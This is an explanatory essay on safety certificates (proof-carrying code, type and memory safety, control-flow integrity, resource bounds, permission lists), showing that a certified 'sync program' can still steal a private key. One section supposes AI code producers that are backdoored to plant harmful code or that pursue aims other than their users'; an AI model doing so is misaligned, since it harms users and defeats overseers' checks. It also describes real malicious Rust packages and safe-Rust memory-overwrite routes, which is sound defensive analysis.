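# Harmful programs that satisfy memory safety and type safety certificates

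## What a safety certificate is and who relies on it

A safety certificate is machine-checkable evidence, shipped with a program, that the program follows a stated set of rules. It can be a formal proof or a set of type annotations, for example. The *code producer* writes the program and its certificate. The *code consumer* runs the program and sets the *policy*, the exact statement of what the program may do. Software called a *checker* accepts or rejects the certificate. The scheme is attractive because the consumer need not trust the producer. Computer scientists developed it in the 1990s for code that arrived over a network or ran inside an operating system, and some now propose it for code that AI systems write and pass to one another.

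The best-known policies are memory safety and type safety, and a program can satisfy both and still steal its user's data. Consider a small program, the sync program, that backs up a user's notes. The policy lets it read files and send bytes to a server, because any backup program must do both. Suppose its author wrote it to read the file holding the user's private key, the secret used to log in to other machines, and upload that instead. The program never touches memory that does not belong to it and never uses a number as an address. It calls only functions that the policy allows, with arguments of the right type. Its certificate is therefore valid, and the checker correctly accepts it, even though the program sends the user's key to a stranger.

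### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996) introduced the clearest model of such a certificate, proof-carrying code, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* to solve a problem in operating systems. An application usually needs only a few of the network packets that reach a computer. The fastest way to select them is to let the application install a small filter inside the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. But machine code inside the kernel can overwrite anything there. One standard remedy was to interpret the filter and check its memory accesses as it ran, which was slow. Necula and Lee did all of the checking before the filter first ran.

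The consumer, here the kernel, first publishes a policy. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) divides this policy into safety rules and an interface. The safety rules list the operations a program may perform and the condition under which each is safe. The interface specifies what must be true when the consumer calls the program, and what the program must make true before it returns or calls one of the consumer's functions. Under the rules for packet filters, a filter could read only the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, which ensured that it would finish. It also had to leave certain registers unchanged.

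The producer then compiles the program and derives a logical formula, called the verification condition, from the machine code. If the formula is true, no instruction in the program can break the rules. The producer proves the formula and attaches the proof to the code. Proving the formula is the hard part, and no algorithm can do it for every program, though the producer can make it easier by adding run-time checks to the code.

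When the package arrives, the consumer derives the formula again from the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves that formula. If it does, the consumer can run the code any number of times without further checks.

The division of labour works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The checker only has to confirm that each step follows by a permitted rule, and Necula and Lee wrote theirs in about five pages of C. It validated the proofs for their four packet filters in 1 to 3 milliseconds each. The filters then ran about ten times faster than interpreted ones. In the case they worked out, the time saved made up for the validation time after 1,200 packets, a little over a second of traffic on the network they measured.

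A smaller example from the same paper makes plain what such a proof is about. A kernel keeps a table with one entry per process, and each entry consists of a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. A process may install code that works on its own entry, whose address the kernel places in register r0. Leaving aside a condition on the size of register values, the kernel guarantees this much to the code:

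rd(r0) ∧ rd(r0 + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8))

Here rd(a) means that the code may read address a, and wr(a) means that it may also write there. So the code may read both words, and may write the data word if the tag is nonzero. Necula and Lee's sample program adds one to the data word when the tag is nonzero. Its verification condition requires both words to be readable, and the data word to be writable whenever the tag is nonzero. This condition follows from the kernel's guarantee in a few steps.

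The formula doesn't restrict the value that the program writes, so a program that replaced the data word with zero or garbage would have to meet essentially the same condition and could carry essentially the same proof. A policy can constrain the final state through a postcondition, but Necula and Lee set theirs to "true", which every final state satisfies. A policy could require more, they note, for instance that the program acquire a lock before it writes and release it before it returns, but someone must first think of the requirement and write it down.

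### Types as certificates, and what the consumer must trust

Few producers ship formal proofs with their software, but many ship types. Necula's later textbook chapter *Proof-Carrying Code*, which has the same title as the 1997 paper, treats the bytecode verifiers of Java and Microsoft's CLI (the platform beneath .NET) as instances of the same idea. These verifiers use type declarations in the program file to check the code before it runs. Typed assembly language extends type information to machine instructions. Foundational proof-carrying code reduces the verifier to a minimum and requires the producer to supply detailed proofs of everything else. Ordinary type checking also fits the pattern when a consumer compiles someone else's source code in a language such as Rust, with the annotations in the source serving as the certificate and the typing rules as the policy.

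Memory safety means that a program reads and writes only memory that the system has given it, and only while it is still entitled to use it. A program breaks this rule if it reads past the end of an array or keeps using a block of memory after handing it back. Type safety means that a program never applies an operation to a value of the wrong kind. Necula and Lee give the example of a file descriptor, the integer a program uses to refer to an open file. Adding one to a descriptor breaks type safety because the program may only pass the descriptor back to the system, not do arithmetic on it.

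The *trusted computing base* is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to be true. In proof-carrying code, it includes the checker, the routine that derives the verification condition, the proof rules, and the processor description on which the rules rest. It excludes the producer's tools. Mobius' *Proof Carrying Code*, a research project's summary of the technique, notes that these tools include the certifying compiler, which generates the proof along with the code. If that compiler makes a mistake that breaks the policy, no valid proof will fit the resulting code. In *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel and Felty (2000) state more generally that only bugs on the consumer's side can compromise safety, which is a reason to keep that side small. They remark that a just-in-time compiler, which translates bytecode to machine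 code as the program runs, may reach a million lines and therefore cannot be free of bugs. Checkers also have errors, which can let a false certificate through, but the sync program does not depend on any such error.

Unlike a safety certificate, a digital signature shows only where code came from. Necula and Lee point out that one can sign an unsafe program just as easily as a safe one. Necula adds that even trusted people, and the compilers they write, sometimes make errors or act maliciously.

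### Vulnerable programs and harmful programs

The case for memory safety mostly concerns programs whose authors meant well. A *vulnerable program* contains a mistake that an outsider can exploit to harm its user. For example, a server might copy an overlong request past the end of a buffer, which could let an attacker overwrite something important with the excess bytes. A *harmful program* does damage by running exactly as written.

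A certificate of memory safety excludes a large class of vulnerable programs, such as those with exploitable overflows, but it does not exclude the sync program. The author of a harmful program is also in a much better position than someone attacking a vulnerable one, who is limited to the mistakes already in it. The author can read the consumer's published policy in advance and choose any program that satisfies it.

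Such attacks happen in memory-safe languages. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay by a former doctoral student of Necula's, describes the event-stream incident, in which a new maintainer took over a popular JavaScript package and hid an attack in it that took effect only in narrow circumstances connected with bitcoin. The attack did not need direct access to memory addresses, which JavaScript does not give programs.

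Appel and Felty write in their opening paragraph that a host running an untrusted program may want some assurance that it "does no harm", meaning that it does not use unauthorised resources, read private data or overwrite valuable data. The policy they describe two sentences later covers only the conditions for reading or writing a word of memory and the permitted use of resources such as processor time. Such a policy protects private data in the host's own memory, but the private key is in a file, which the sync program reads by calling a function that the policy allows.

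### When the producer is an AI system

AI systems now produce more code than any consumer can read. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from Zig, where programmers manage memory by hand, to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. Up to 64 instances of Anthropic's model Claude worked at once, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at the peak, and the port took 11 days in May 2026. The merged change added more than a million lines. Sumner read a good deal of it himself, but he relied mainly on other instances of Claude to review the code and on a test suite with over a million assertions. These figures are his own, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in the installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's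 programming tool, and concluded that the new Bun already runs on millions of devices.

A memory-safety certificate is close to ideal for this job. Many of the bugs in the Zig version came from using memory after freeing it, freeing it twice or failing to free it on an error path. Sumner argued that Rust's safe subset turns the first two into compiler errors and largely prevents the third by freeing memory automatically. But the guarantee does not fully cover the roughly 4 per cent of the new code that sits inside blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust permits operations that its compiler cannot verify. Most of those blocks are single lines that deal with C or C++ code. One reviewing instance caught a bug in which Rust code that had compiled cleanly freed a handle that a C library was still using.

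The port also introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and several were unrelated to memory safety. In one, a call that updated the development server's records was inside a debugging assertion. In Zig the call ran in every build, but Rust removes such assertions from release builds, so the release build passed type checking but skipped the update.

Those were honest errors, the first of four ways in which an AI system can fail the consumer of its code:

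- The system makes a mistake while trying to do what its user asked.
- A malicious user asks it for a harmful program and passes the result on to somebody else.
- Someone has tampered with the model, through its training data or its weights, so that it plants harmful code in otherwise good work.
- The model pursues some aim other than the one its user gave it, and writes code that serves that aim.

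*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* gives a similar list for AI agents that trade code. The supplier may intend harm, an attacker may have compromised the supplier, or someone may have introduced a bug in good faith. The essay calls the last of these the most dangerous, on the grounds that mainstream supply-chain security offers little protection against it. It argues from principle and gives no measurements. The certificate works best against honest mistakes, because the checker will reject a bug that corrupts memory, whatever the producer believed about the code. The check doesn't depend on motive in the other cases either, so the consumer need not find out whether a model is honest. But someone who intends harm can design the program to do it while staying inside the policy.

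Necula considers what happens if someone intercepts a certified program on its way to the consumer. If the intruder changes the code, the verification condition will probably change too, and the old proof will no longer fit. If the intruder changes the proof, it will either fail to check or prove the wrong formula. An intruder who changes both carefully enough can get the new program accepted. That program will satisfy the safety policy, as the old one did, but it could still do harm that the policy doesn't cover. Necula and Lee's introduction mentions the policy when it describes this case, but their conclusion says only that any alteration is "either detected or harmless". The conclusion to Necula's 1997 paper includes the qualification, saying "either detected or harmless with respect to the safety policy".

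By that standard, an intruder does nothing harmful by replacing an honest sync program with the one that uploads the private key and enclosing a new proof. As the *Matrix* essay puts it, a proof "is only as good as the theorem that it proves". To guard against the second program, a consumer needs a policy that rules it out but that a producer can still prove the honest program satisfies.

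## What memory safety and type safety prove

Memory safety and type safety both amount to the claim that a program never gets stuck. Appel and Felten (2001), in *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code*, give this claim a precise form. They model the state of a machine as a register bank r and a memory m, each a function from integers to integers. A relation, written ↦, links each state to the one that follows when the machine executes a single instruction. They leave the relation partial on purpose, so that some states have no successor. If the program counter points at a number that doesn't encode any instruction, for example, there is no next state and the machine is stuck. A state is safe if no stuck state can be reached from it:

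safe(r, m) = for all r′, m′: if (r, m) ↦* (r′, m′), then there are r″, m″ such that (r′, m′) ↦ (r″, m″)

The symbol ↦* stands for any number of steps, so the formula means that every reachable state has a legal next step. A program is safe if this holds for every possible starting state.

So far the definition rules out only illegal instructions. To obtain memory safety, Appel and Felten restrict which steps are legal by adding the condition readable(x) to the load instruction and writable(x) to the store instruction, where x is the address being read or written. In the model, a load from a forbidden address then has no next state. A real processor might carry out the load, but a program with a valid proof never attempts it. Appel and Felten compare this to imaginary hardware that guards every byte of memory. A proof that a program never sets off the guard lets the consumer run the program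 on a machine without one.

Both conditions must depend on the current state as well as the address. When a program requests more memory from the host, new addresses become readable, and when it returns a block, the addresses in that block stop being readable. If readable(x) depended only on x, an address would be readable either always or never, and no rule could forbid a program from using a block after returning it.

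The definition does not require the program to do anything useful. A program that loops forever without touching memory is safe.

### Progress and preservation

Nobody can inspect every reachable state, so a safety proof relies on an invariant, a property that holds at the start and still holds after every step. Appel and Felty use such a rule, which requires the producer to find a property that is true of the starting state. Any state with that property must either be one the producer has already shown to be safe, or have a next step that leads to another state with the property.

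The first example is a two-instruction program that loads the word at the address in register 1, then jumps to the return address in register 7. Before the load, the invariant requires register 1 to hold a readable address and register 7 to hold a valid return address. Before the jump, it requires only the condition on register 7, and the proof does not use the loaded value.

Type safety has the same structure, and its standard statement consists of two theorems:

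- **Progress:** a well-typed program has either finished or can take another step.
- **Preservation:** if a well-typed program takes a step, the result is also well typed.

For type safety, the invariant is that the program is well typed, and a program is stuck when it tries to apply an operation to a value of the wrong kind. Progress means that a well-typed program isn't stuck, and preservation means that it stays well typed as it runs, so it never becomes stuck.

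In Appel and Felty's system, a type is a condition on a value and the memory it refers to. A value v is a pair of integers if addresses v and v + 1 are readable and each contains an integer. Any one-word bit pattern can serve as an integer, so they define the integer type's condition as "true". The consumer therefore learns nothing about a word from a proof that it is an integer.

### Rules for host functions

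A program can affect things beyond its own registers and memory only by calling functions that the host provides. Appel and Felten's rule for each such function specifies the function's location in memory, a precondition on the program's state at the time of the call, and a relation between the program's states before and after the call. A call is safe if the precondition holds and every state that the relation allows on return is safe.

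The example function `read` copies n words into memory, starting at an address that the program supplies. Its precondition is that n is not negative and that the target addresses are readable. The relation guarantees that every other readable word stays unchanged. As printed, the precondition does not require the target addresses to be writable, so a program could get the host to overwrite a word that the program is not allowed to overwrite itself. This is probably a slip, but a host that adopted the rule unchanged would allow such overwrites.

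The rule for print is simpler. The program puts an integer in register 1 and jumps to the function, which prints the integer and returns. The call is safe if the program can continue safely from the return address with its readable memory and other registers unchanged. The rule applies to all r and m, so register 1 can contain any integer. A program could print a page number or, one character code at a time, a password, and the same rule would apply. Appel and Felten note that the call affects the outside world but changes only the program counter in the program's own state. Their definition of safety concerns only the state of the machine, so the printed integer does not affect whether the call is safe.

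Memory safety still matters for harmful programs, because it limits them to the functions the host lets them call. Appel and Felten describe a host that records in ordinary memory which addresses the program may read. A program that could write to that record could give itself access to everything, but a memory-safe program can't write to it.

### The sync program and the substitution argument

The sync program needs two host functions, which appear in the first two lines below. The producer writes the rest.

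```
read_file : Path → Bytes
send      : (Host, Bytes) → Unit

server : Host = host("backup")
source : Path = path("/home/ana/notes.txt")

sync():
    data : Bytes = read_file(source)
    if length(data) > 0:
        send(server, data)
```

Unit is the type of a result that carries no information. The program is well typed. The function read_file accepts any Path, including source, and returns Bytes, so data has type Bytes. The length of data is a number, and comparing it with zero gives the true-or-false value that "if" requires. The function send needs a Host and some Bytes, which are the types of server and data.

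Replacing "/home/ana/notes.txt" with "/home/ana/private_key" still gives a valid Path and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. The checker goes through the same steps and accepts the new program.

The same substitution works in any program under ordinary typing rules. Suppose C[e] is a well-typed program that contains an expression e of type T. The rules use only the type of e to type the surrounding program. For instance, the rule for send(host, bytes) allows any expression of type Bytes as the second argument. Let e′ be another expression of type T that uses only variables available where e appears. Replacing the derivation for e with the one for e′ inside the derivation for C[e] gives a valid derivation for C[e′]. A checker that accepts the honest program must therefore accept the harmful one.

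A consumer could not fix this by making the proof less general. The backup program has to be safe whatever the user's notes contain, so its proof must cover every possible string of bytes, including the private key.

The harmless and harmful versions of the sync program both satisfy memory safety and type safety, so proving these properties does not rule out harm. Any policy that depends only on which host functions a program calls and in what order must also accept both versions or reject both, because each reads one file and then sends once.

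A policy that distinguishes the private key from the notes could rule out the harmful version of the sync program. The consumer could put a precondition on the path that a program passes to read_file, or give secret data a separate type that send does not accept, as information-flow policies do with labels. Appel and Felten also show how to write policies about output, using variables that exist only in the proof and record everything the program has received and sent. One of their policies allows a program to send a network packet only if it is identical to one the program received earlier. A consumer could similarly require everything the sync program sends to come from the notes file, and the harmful version would then have no valid proof. But another of their example policies requires a program to copy all its output to a log, and the harmful version could comply by writing the private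 key there as well.

In May 2025, someone published two real programs of this kind, faster_log and async_println, on crates.io, the public registry of Rust packages. Pearce (2025), in *crates.io*, describes them on behalf of the team that runs the registry. Both were copies of a legitimate logging package, and their logging worked. The original had a feature that went through the files in a directory, and the attacker added code to it that searched those files for cryptocurrency keys and sent any matches to a server. The team deleted both packages in September, after 8,424 downloads, though that figure doesn't show how many people ran the code. *Two Malicious Rust Crates Impersonate Popular Logger to Steal Wallet Keys* (Boychenko, 2025) reproduces the code that stole the keys. That code reads files through Rust's standard library, sends the results with an ordinary web client and contains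 no unsafe block.

### Why a ban on unsafe code is not a sandbox

The compiler can reject every Rust package that contains an unsafe block, but a package that passes this check can still read files and send them away, and it can still violate memory safety. On Linux, a process can open its own memory as a file, /proc/self/mem. *Counterexamples in Safe Rust* (Hassnain and Stanford, 2024) presents a short function, written entirely in safe Rust, that opens this file and overwrites the memory at an address the caller chooses. The compiler treats this as an ordinary write to a file because the path has the same type as any other path.

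In Appel and Felten's terms, the fault lies in the description of a host function. Rust's guarantee holds only if writing to a file doesn't change the program's own variables, but writing to /proc/self/mem can change them. A program that does this can therefore break the memory safety that the compiler was supposed to have established.

Hassnain and Stanford list four other routes. Safe code can start another program, such as a debugger that alters the memory of the process that launched it, although their example needs administrator rights. It can change an environment variable so that a familiar command runs the attacker's program instead. It can exploit a bug in the compiler. A package can also include a build script, which runs on the user's machine during compilation. Their example script installs a wrapper around the Rust toolchain that can tamper with whatever the user compiles next.

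They also ran their examples through five analysis and verification tools for Rust. All five missed the build script, and none clearly identified the problem in the two examples that used /proc/self/mem. Some tools accepted that code, while others gave an ambiguous result or a general warning, usually because the code used a function they did not support. The tools may have improved since 2024.

On 20 August 2026, the Rust security team confirmed that the build script of a package called proc-macro1 downloaded a malicious payload (Rust Blog, *Supply chain attack on arrayref*, 2026). Someone had also published a new version of arrayref, a popular package, that depended on proc-macro1. The team thinks the attacker probably compromised the computer or credentials of arrayref's author. Anyone who compiled the new version of arrayref would have run the build script, even if they never started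 the finished program.

Rust's developers do not claim to protect users from malicious code. The Rust Project's *Module io*, a page of the standard library's documentation, limits the safety guarantees to "what the program itself can do". It classes /proc/self/mem, debuggers and people with physical access to the hardware as external to the program, even when the program controls the external entity. Blocking such access completely requires a sandbox, which the standard library does not aim to provide. The Rust Project's *Security policy* states that, unless otherwise noted, the compiler and its companion tools assume that users have reviewed all their source code and dependencies and that none of it is malicious.

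The Rust Project's *Project Zero* aims to fix every known soundness bug in the type system. That would close many of the holes in the compiler, but it would not restrict how programs use files, commands, build scripts and environment variables. A forum post by mbrubeck, reproduced in *TWiR quote of the week*, adds that an error in any third-party library can also let malicious safe code do anything. It concludes that Rust's checks are very good at limiting accidental vulnerabilities but are "not a sandbox system".

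A sandbox controls which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach while it runs. It could block /proc/self/mem, and it could stop the harmful sync program if the consumer gave the program access only to the notes. But this protection would come from the consumer's decision about which files to allow, and the sync program's types contain no information about which files are private.

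### What memory safety achieves in practice

The best recent figures come from Google's Android, where developers write a growing share of new code in Rust. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, from above 70 per cent in 2019. The count covers changes to the Android platform in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust, including open-source code from outside Google. Vander Stoep published the 2025 figure in November, but expected it to change little by the end of the year because Android works to a 90-day patching window. The share could fall only because other kinds of flaw had become more common, so the density of flaws in the code is a better measure.

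Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for Android's C and C++ code is about 1,000 per million. The Rust flaw was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image library. Google fixed it before any public release, and Android's memory allocator would have prevented an attacker from exploiting it. Vander Stoep still counted it to keep the estimate conservative.

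A rate based on a single flaw is very uncertain, but the gap is too wide for chance to explain. Five more flaws would only raise the Rust figure to 1.2 per million lines. A more serious objection is that the Rust code is generally newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Vander Stoep also does not explain how Google calculated the historical figure for C and C++. Even so, the Rust code would need thousands of undiscovered flaws for the two rates to match.

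The unsafe blocks also seem to have fewer memory errors than their reputation suggests. They make up about 4 per cent of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines. At the historical rate for C and C++, that much code would contain about 200 memory safety vulnerabilities. The real number is much lower. Vander Stoep isn't sure why, but suggests that developers review unsafe blocks more closely and confine them behind safe interfaces, and that most of Rust's checks still apply inside them.

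All these figures concern vulnerable programs. The harmful sync program has no memory errors, so adding it to Android would slightly lower Android's number of memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines.

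## What control-flow integrity and resource bounds add

Besides memory safety, a consumer can ask for control-flow integrity and resource bounds. Control-flow integrity restricts execution to routes fixed in advance, and resource bounds limit how much processor time, memory or network traffic a program uses. Both exclude real attacks, but they still allow the sync program that uploads a private key, because it follows the same route as the harmless version and probably uses fewer resources.

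### The control-flow graph and the check at each jump

*Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) aims to protect existing software with undiscovered memory errors. An attacker typically uses a bug, such as a buffer overflow, to change data in memory, and the changed data then sends execution somewhere the programmer never intended. Abadi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls all of the program's data memory, and they block the attempt to redirect execution.

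They rely on a control-flow graph, which has an edge from each instruction to every instruction that may come next. An analysis of the source code or machine code can produce this graph, as can a record of the program's past runs, or someone can write it by hand as a policy. If G is the set of edges and the program executes the instructions at addresses p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, control-flow integrity requires that

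(pᵢ, pᵢ₊₁) ∈ G for every i

even if the attacker rewrites the data memory between steps.

Most jumps have a fixed destination, which a checker can compare with the control-flow graph before the program runs. Computed jumps are harder to check because their destination depends on data. They include returns, which go back to wherever the call came from, and calls through a function pointer. For these, a tool rewrites the machine code to put a numeric label at each permitted destination and, before each computed jump, a check that the destination has the right label.

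Abadi and colleagues give an example in which a function called sort2 sorts two arrays, calling sort once with the comparison function lt (less than) and once with gt (greater than). Both comparison functions start with label 17, and sort calls its comparison function only if it finds 17 at the destination. An attacker who overwrites the pointer to the comparison function with the address of a dangerous system function gains nothing unless that function also starts with 17. Returns are restricted in the same way, so the comparison functions can return only to label 23, inside sort, and sort can return only to label 55, which follows each call to sort in sort2.

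The checks also prevent jumps into the middle of an instruction. x86 instructions vary in length, and on Linux the bytes CD 80 make a system call. The same two bytes occur inside 25 CD 80 00 00, an ordinary arithmetic instruction. A program that jumps to the second byte of that instruction makes a system call that does not appear in its listing.

The consumer does not have to trust the tool that rewrites the machine code, because confirming that the labels and checks are in place is simpler than inserting them, just as checking a proof is simpler than finding one. Abadi and colleagues proved that the checks work on an abstract machine with a reduced instruction set, and *A Theory of Secure Control-Flow* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) states the hypotheses and guarantees precisely. Under those hypotheses, even an attacker with full control of the data cannot make the program execute any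 instruction outside the graph.

A proof of memory safety or type safety already restricts where a program can jump. But these proofs usually assume that only the program changes its data memory. If a faulty C library in the same process overwrites a pointer, that assumption fails, but control-flow integrity still holds. Abadi and colleagues thought that their technique might in the long term offer narrower benefits than proof-carrying code or typed assembly language. Its advantage was that people could apply it to existing programs.

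### Attacks that stay inside the graph

In the sorting example, label 55 follows both calls to sort, so an attacker who changes the return address during the first call can make sort return to the point after the second. The program then never sorts the second array, even though every jump it makes is in the control-flow graph. A shadow call stack, which is a protected second copy of the return addresses, prevents this attack. Abadi and colleagues built one on top of their checks.

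*How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software* (2025) describes another remedy, stack integrity, which protects the region of memory that holds return addresses and local variables. A compiler can move every variable that the program reaches through a pointer into a different region, so that an overflow in one of them no longer overwrites a return address. The LLVM compiler already offers a practical version. The paper treats stack integrity and control-flow integrity as complementary, because protecting the stack works only if function calls are also restricted.

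*Control-Flow Bending* (Carlini, Barresi and colleagues, 2015) shows that even when the control-flow graph is as strict as it can be without breaking the program, attackers can still do serious damage by corrupting data and steering execution along permitted edges. Adding a shadow stack stopped attackers from running arbitrary code in three of six cases. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider shadow stacks necessary, though their results show that they are not always sufficient. The underlying problem is that at each jump the attacker may choose any destination the graph permits, whether or not it makes sense at that moment (Chaos Computer Club talk summary, 2015).

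An attacker may not need to redirect any jumps. Hu, Shinde and colleagues (2016) showed in *Data-Oriented Programming* how an attacker can corrupt only ordinary data, such as counters and buffer addresses, to make a program's existing loops carry out a computation the attacker chooses. In some real programs, this allowed arbitrary computation.

All these attackers start from a memory error in somebody else's program. Someone writing a harmful program doesn't need one, because the control-flow graph is derived from the code they write. In the sync program, execution goes from read_file to the test on the length, then either to send or to the end. Changing the file path from the notes to the private key leaves this graph the same. If the writer instead added a routine to search the disk for keys, the graph would include that routine too.

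A consumer could write the control-flow graph instead of deriving it from the program, and leave out any edge that leads to `send`. That would stop the theft, but also the backup.

Control-flow integrity helps indirectly against a harmful program. Suppose the consumer inserts a check before every call to read_file to confirm that the path is the one for the notes. A hostile program might try to jump past the check, or reach a system call hidden inside another instruction. Abadi and colleagues recommend control-flow integrity as a foundation for such checks because it stops a program from bypassing them.

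### Budgets, gas and certified bounds

Memory safety lets a program loop forever, because it requires only that there is always a legal next step. An instruction budget changes that. One way to express it is to add a counter k to the machine's state, alongside the registers r and the memory m:

(r, m, k) ↦ (r′, m′, k − 1) if (r, m) ↦ (r′, m′) and k > 0

Each instruction lowers the counter k by one, and when k reaches zero there is no next step. An endless loop now gets stuck, so it has no valid safety proof. If returning to the host counts as finishing, any program with a proof returns within k instructions.

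Necula and Lee mentioned in 1996 that a policy could cover resource use as well as memory. Their packet filters could only jump forwards, so a filter's length already limited its running time. A program with loops needs a proof that relates the number of repetitions to something the consumer knows, such as the size of the input. It may also need a different checker. In the system Necula's textbook chapter describes, the consumer can set conditions on memory operations, function calls and returns. These conditions can limit a call's arguments, but a resource budget also has to count additions and jumps.

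A host can also count a program's operations as it runs. Ethereum, a blockchain on which people run one another's programs, charges for each operation in units called gas. The person who starts a program sets a maximum. If the program exceeds it, Ethereum undoes the program's changes but keeps the fee. Metering needs no proof and works on any program. However, the host learns that a program needs too many resources only after using them, and a host that cannot undo changes may have to clean up a half-finished job.

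A certified resource bound shows, before a program starts, that the program will stay within a limit. *Proof-carrying Bytecode* (Gilmore and Prowse, 2005) describes a prototype from the Mobile Resource Guarantees project, which attached such bounds to Java programs. Java's security architecture did not limit resource use and treated denial-of-service attacks as out of scope. The project's compiler produced ordinary Java bytecode together with a proof for Isabelle, a proof assistant. The consumer's software reconstructed a logical description of the program from the received bytecode, and Isabelle checked the proof against that description. A typical policy required memory use to be at most linear in the size of the input, meaning no more than *a·n* + *b* for an input of size *n* and some fixed *a* and *b*.

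Their example program sorts a list by insertion. It sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts the first number where it belongs. The list is a chain of memory cells, each holding one number. In the first version, every insertion copies the cells it passes, so sorting n numbers can create up to n(n + 1)/2 new cells, or 15 for the list 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 in the demonstration.

The second version frees each cell as it is read. An insertion then uses exactly one more cell than it frees, and the sorting function freed one when it set the first number aside. By induction on the length of the list, the second version sorts any list without additional cells. Under a policy that allowed no new cells, the second version would pass and the first would fail, though both print the same result.

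When a proof failed, the prototype warned the user that the code "may have undesirable effects" and, if the user agreed, ran it anyway without the guarantee.

By 1998 Necula and Lee had applied proof-carrying code to mobile agents, which are programs sent to run on other people's computers. Their example policies covered data access and resource use in addition to memory safety. Before running an agent, a host could have proof that the agent would read only the records it was entitled to see and would finish in time. The access rules help more against theft, because they can stop the agent from reading the private key. But an agent that is allowed to read a record and send messages could still send the record to the wrong person within its time limit.

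### Why a budget barely limits theft

Suppose the user's notes take up one megabyte and the sync program uploads them once a day. Any workable budget must allow at least a megabyte of traffic a day. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, or about 0.003 per cent of that. Even the whole file that stores the key is usually no more than a few kilobytes. The harmful version therefore reads less, sends less and finishes sooner than the harmless one, so any upper limit that allows the harmless version also allows the harmful one.

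Tightening the budget makes the backup useless long before it protects the key. At 32 bytes a day, the backup is already useless, but the key still gets out on the first day. Even at one byte a day, it gets out in 32 days. A traffic limit does protect large collections of data. Stealing 100 gigabytes of photographs at a megabyte a day would take 100,000 days, or about 274 years.

A program can do harm while using few resources. *Secure Execution of Mobile Programs* describes an attack through ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that let web pages install small programs. The program looked for Quicken, a personal finance application, and if it found it, added a money transfer to the user's queue of payments. The paper separates system resources, such as memory and processor time, from conceptual resources, such as access to a database, which the host defines and offers through an interface. A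 limit on processor time, a system resource, would not have stopped the transfer, because adding one payment to a queue takes almost none.

Resource bounds protect against harms caused by overuse. A program with a certified limit on instructions cannot hang the machine in an endless loop, and one with a limit on memory cannot use up the memory other programs need. Limits on storage and traffic prevent a program from filling the disk or flooding a network.

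Cryptocurrency mining is a harm of this kind, and for a time it was common in WebAssembly, a low-level language that web browsers run. Browsers check the types in a WebAssembly program before running it, confine it to its own block of memory, and let it jump only to destinations that its structure allows. In *New Kid on the Web*, Musch, Wressnegger and colleagues (2019) looked for WebAssembly on the million most popular websites, as ranked by Alexa. About one site in 600 used it, and more than half of those used it for malicious purposes such as mining, which uses the visitor's electricity to earn money for someone else, or obfuscation, which hides what a page's code does.

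Those figures are now out of date. Coinhive, the best-known service for mining in browsers, closed in March 2019. Hilbig, Lehmann and Pradel (2021) found in *An Empirical Study of Real-World WebAssembly Binaries* that miners made up less than 1 per cent of the WebAssembly programs they collected from the web. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the first percentage is of websites and the second is of distinct programs, and one miner can appear on hundreds of sites. Still, that difference is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

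An instruction budget would have reduced the miners' income, which depends on how much computing they can do. But it could not have distinguished a miner from a game, so a page with a large enough budget for a demanding game could have used all of it for mining.

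## Stealing data through permitted interfaces

To steal data, a program needs permission to read it and permission to send it somewhere. Backup tools, email programs and web browsers need both to work. A typical permission list specifies which resources a program may use but not which data it may send where, so a program with both permissions can send anything it may read to any destination it may contact.

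### Permission pairs and indirect routes

Android apps declare their permissions in a file called a manifest. *Collaborative Verification of Information Flow for a High-Assurance App Store* (Ernst, Just and colleagues, 2014) points out that Android lets an app move data between any two resources listed in its manifest. An app with access to the microphone, the file system and the internet can save a recording on the phone, as a voice recorder should, or send it to a stranger.

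In general, if R is the set of resources a program may read and D is the set of destinations it may send to, a permission list allows every flow in R × D, the set of all pairs with one member from each. Suppose an app shows the weather where the user is and also backs up the user's notes. It needs two flows:

```
location → weather server
notes    → backup server
```

Any choice of R and D that allows the two intended flows must include both resources and both servers, so it also lets the app send the notes to the weather server and the location to the backup server. The user could instead install two apps, each with access to one resource and one server, but that works only if the apps can't pass data to each other.

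Ernst and colleagues propose listing a program's permitted data flows and forbidding all others. A voice recorder's list would contain RECORD_AUDIO → FILESYSTEM, and a reviewer who also found RECORD_AUDIO → INTERNET there would have reason to be suspicious. In their experiments, these lists averaged six lines.

Such a list can still miss an indirect route. Suppose it allows data to flow from user input to files and from files to the internet, but not from user input to the internet. The app can write a password to a file under the first entry and send the file under the second. Ernst and colleagues therefore require the developer to list the combined flow as well, so that the reviewer sees it. Narrower entries can block the route. If user input may go only into a notes folder, and only files from a cat photo folder may go to the internet, the app cannot send the password this way.

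Two apps can also steal data together. One reads the user's contacts and writes them to a shared file, and the other sends the file to a server. Neither app has all the permissions the theft requires. To catch this, Ernst and colleagues would compare the lists for all the apps on a device.

### Least privilege and the sync program

The principle of least privilege is to give each program only the access that its job requires. In the sync program's original setup, the user, Ana, keeps her notes and her private key side by side in /home/ana, so permission to read that folder would include the key. She first has to move the notes into a folder of their own. The consumer can then narrow both functions:

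```
read_file : only paths inside /home/ana/notes/
send      : only to host("backup")
```

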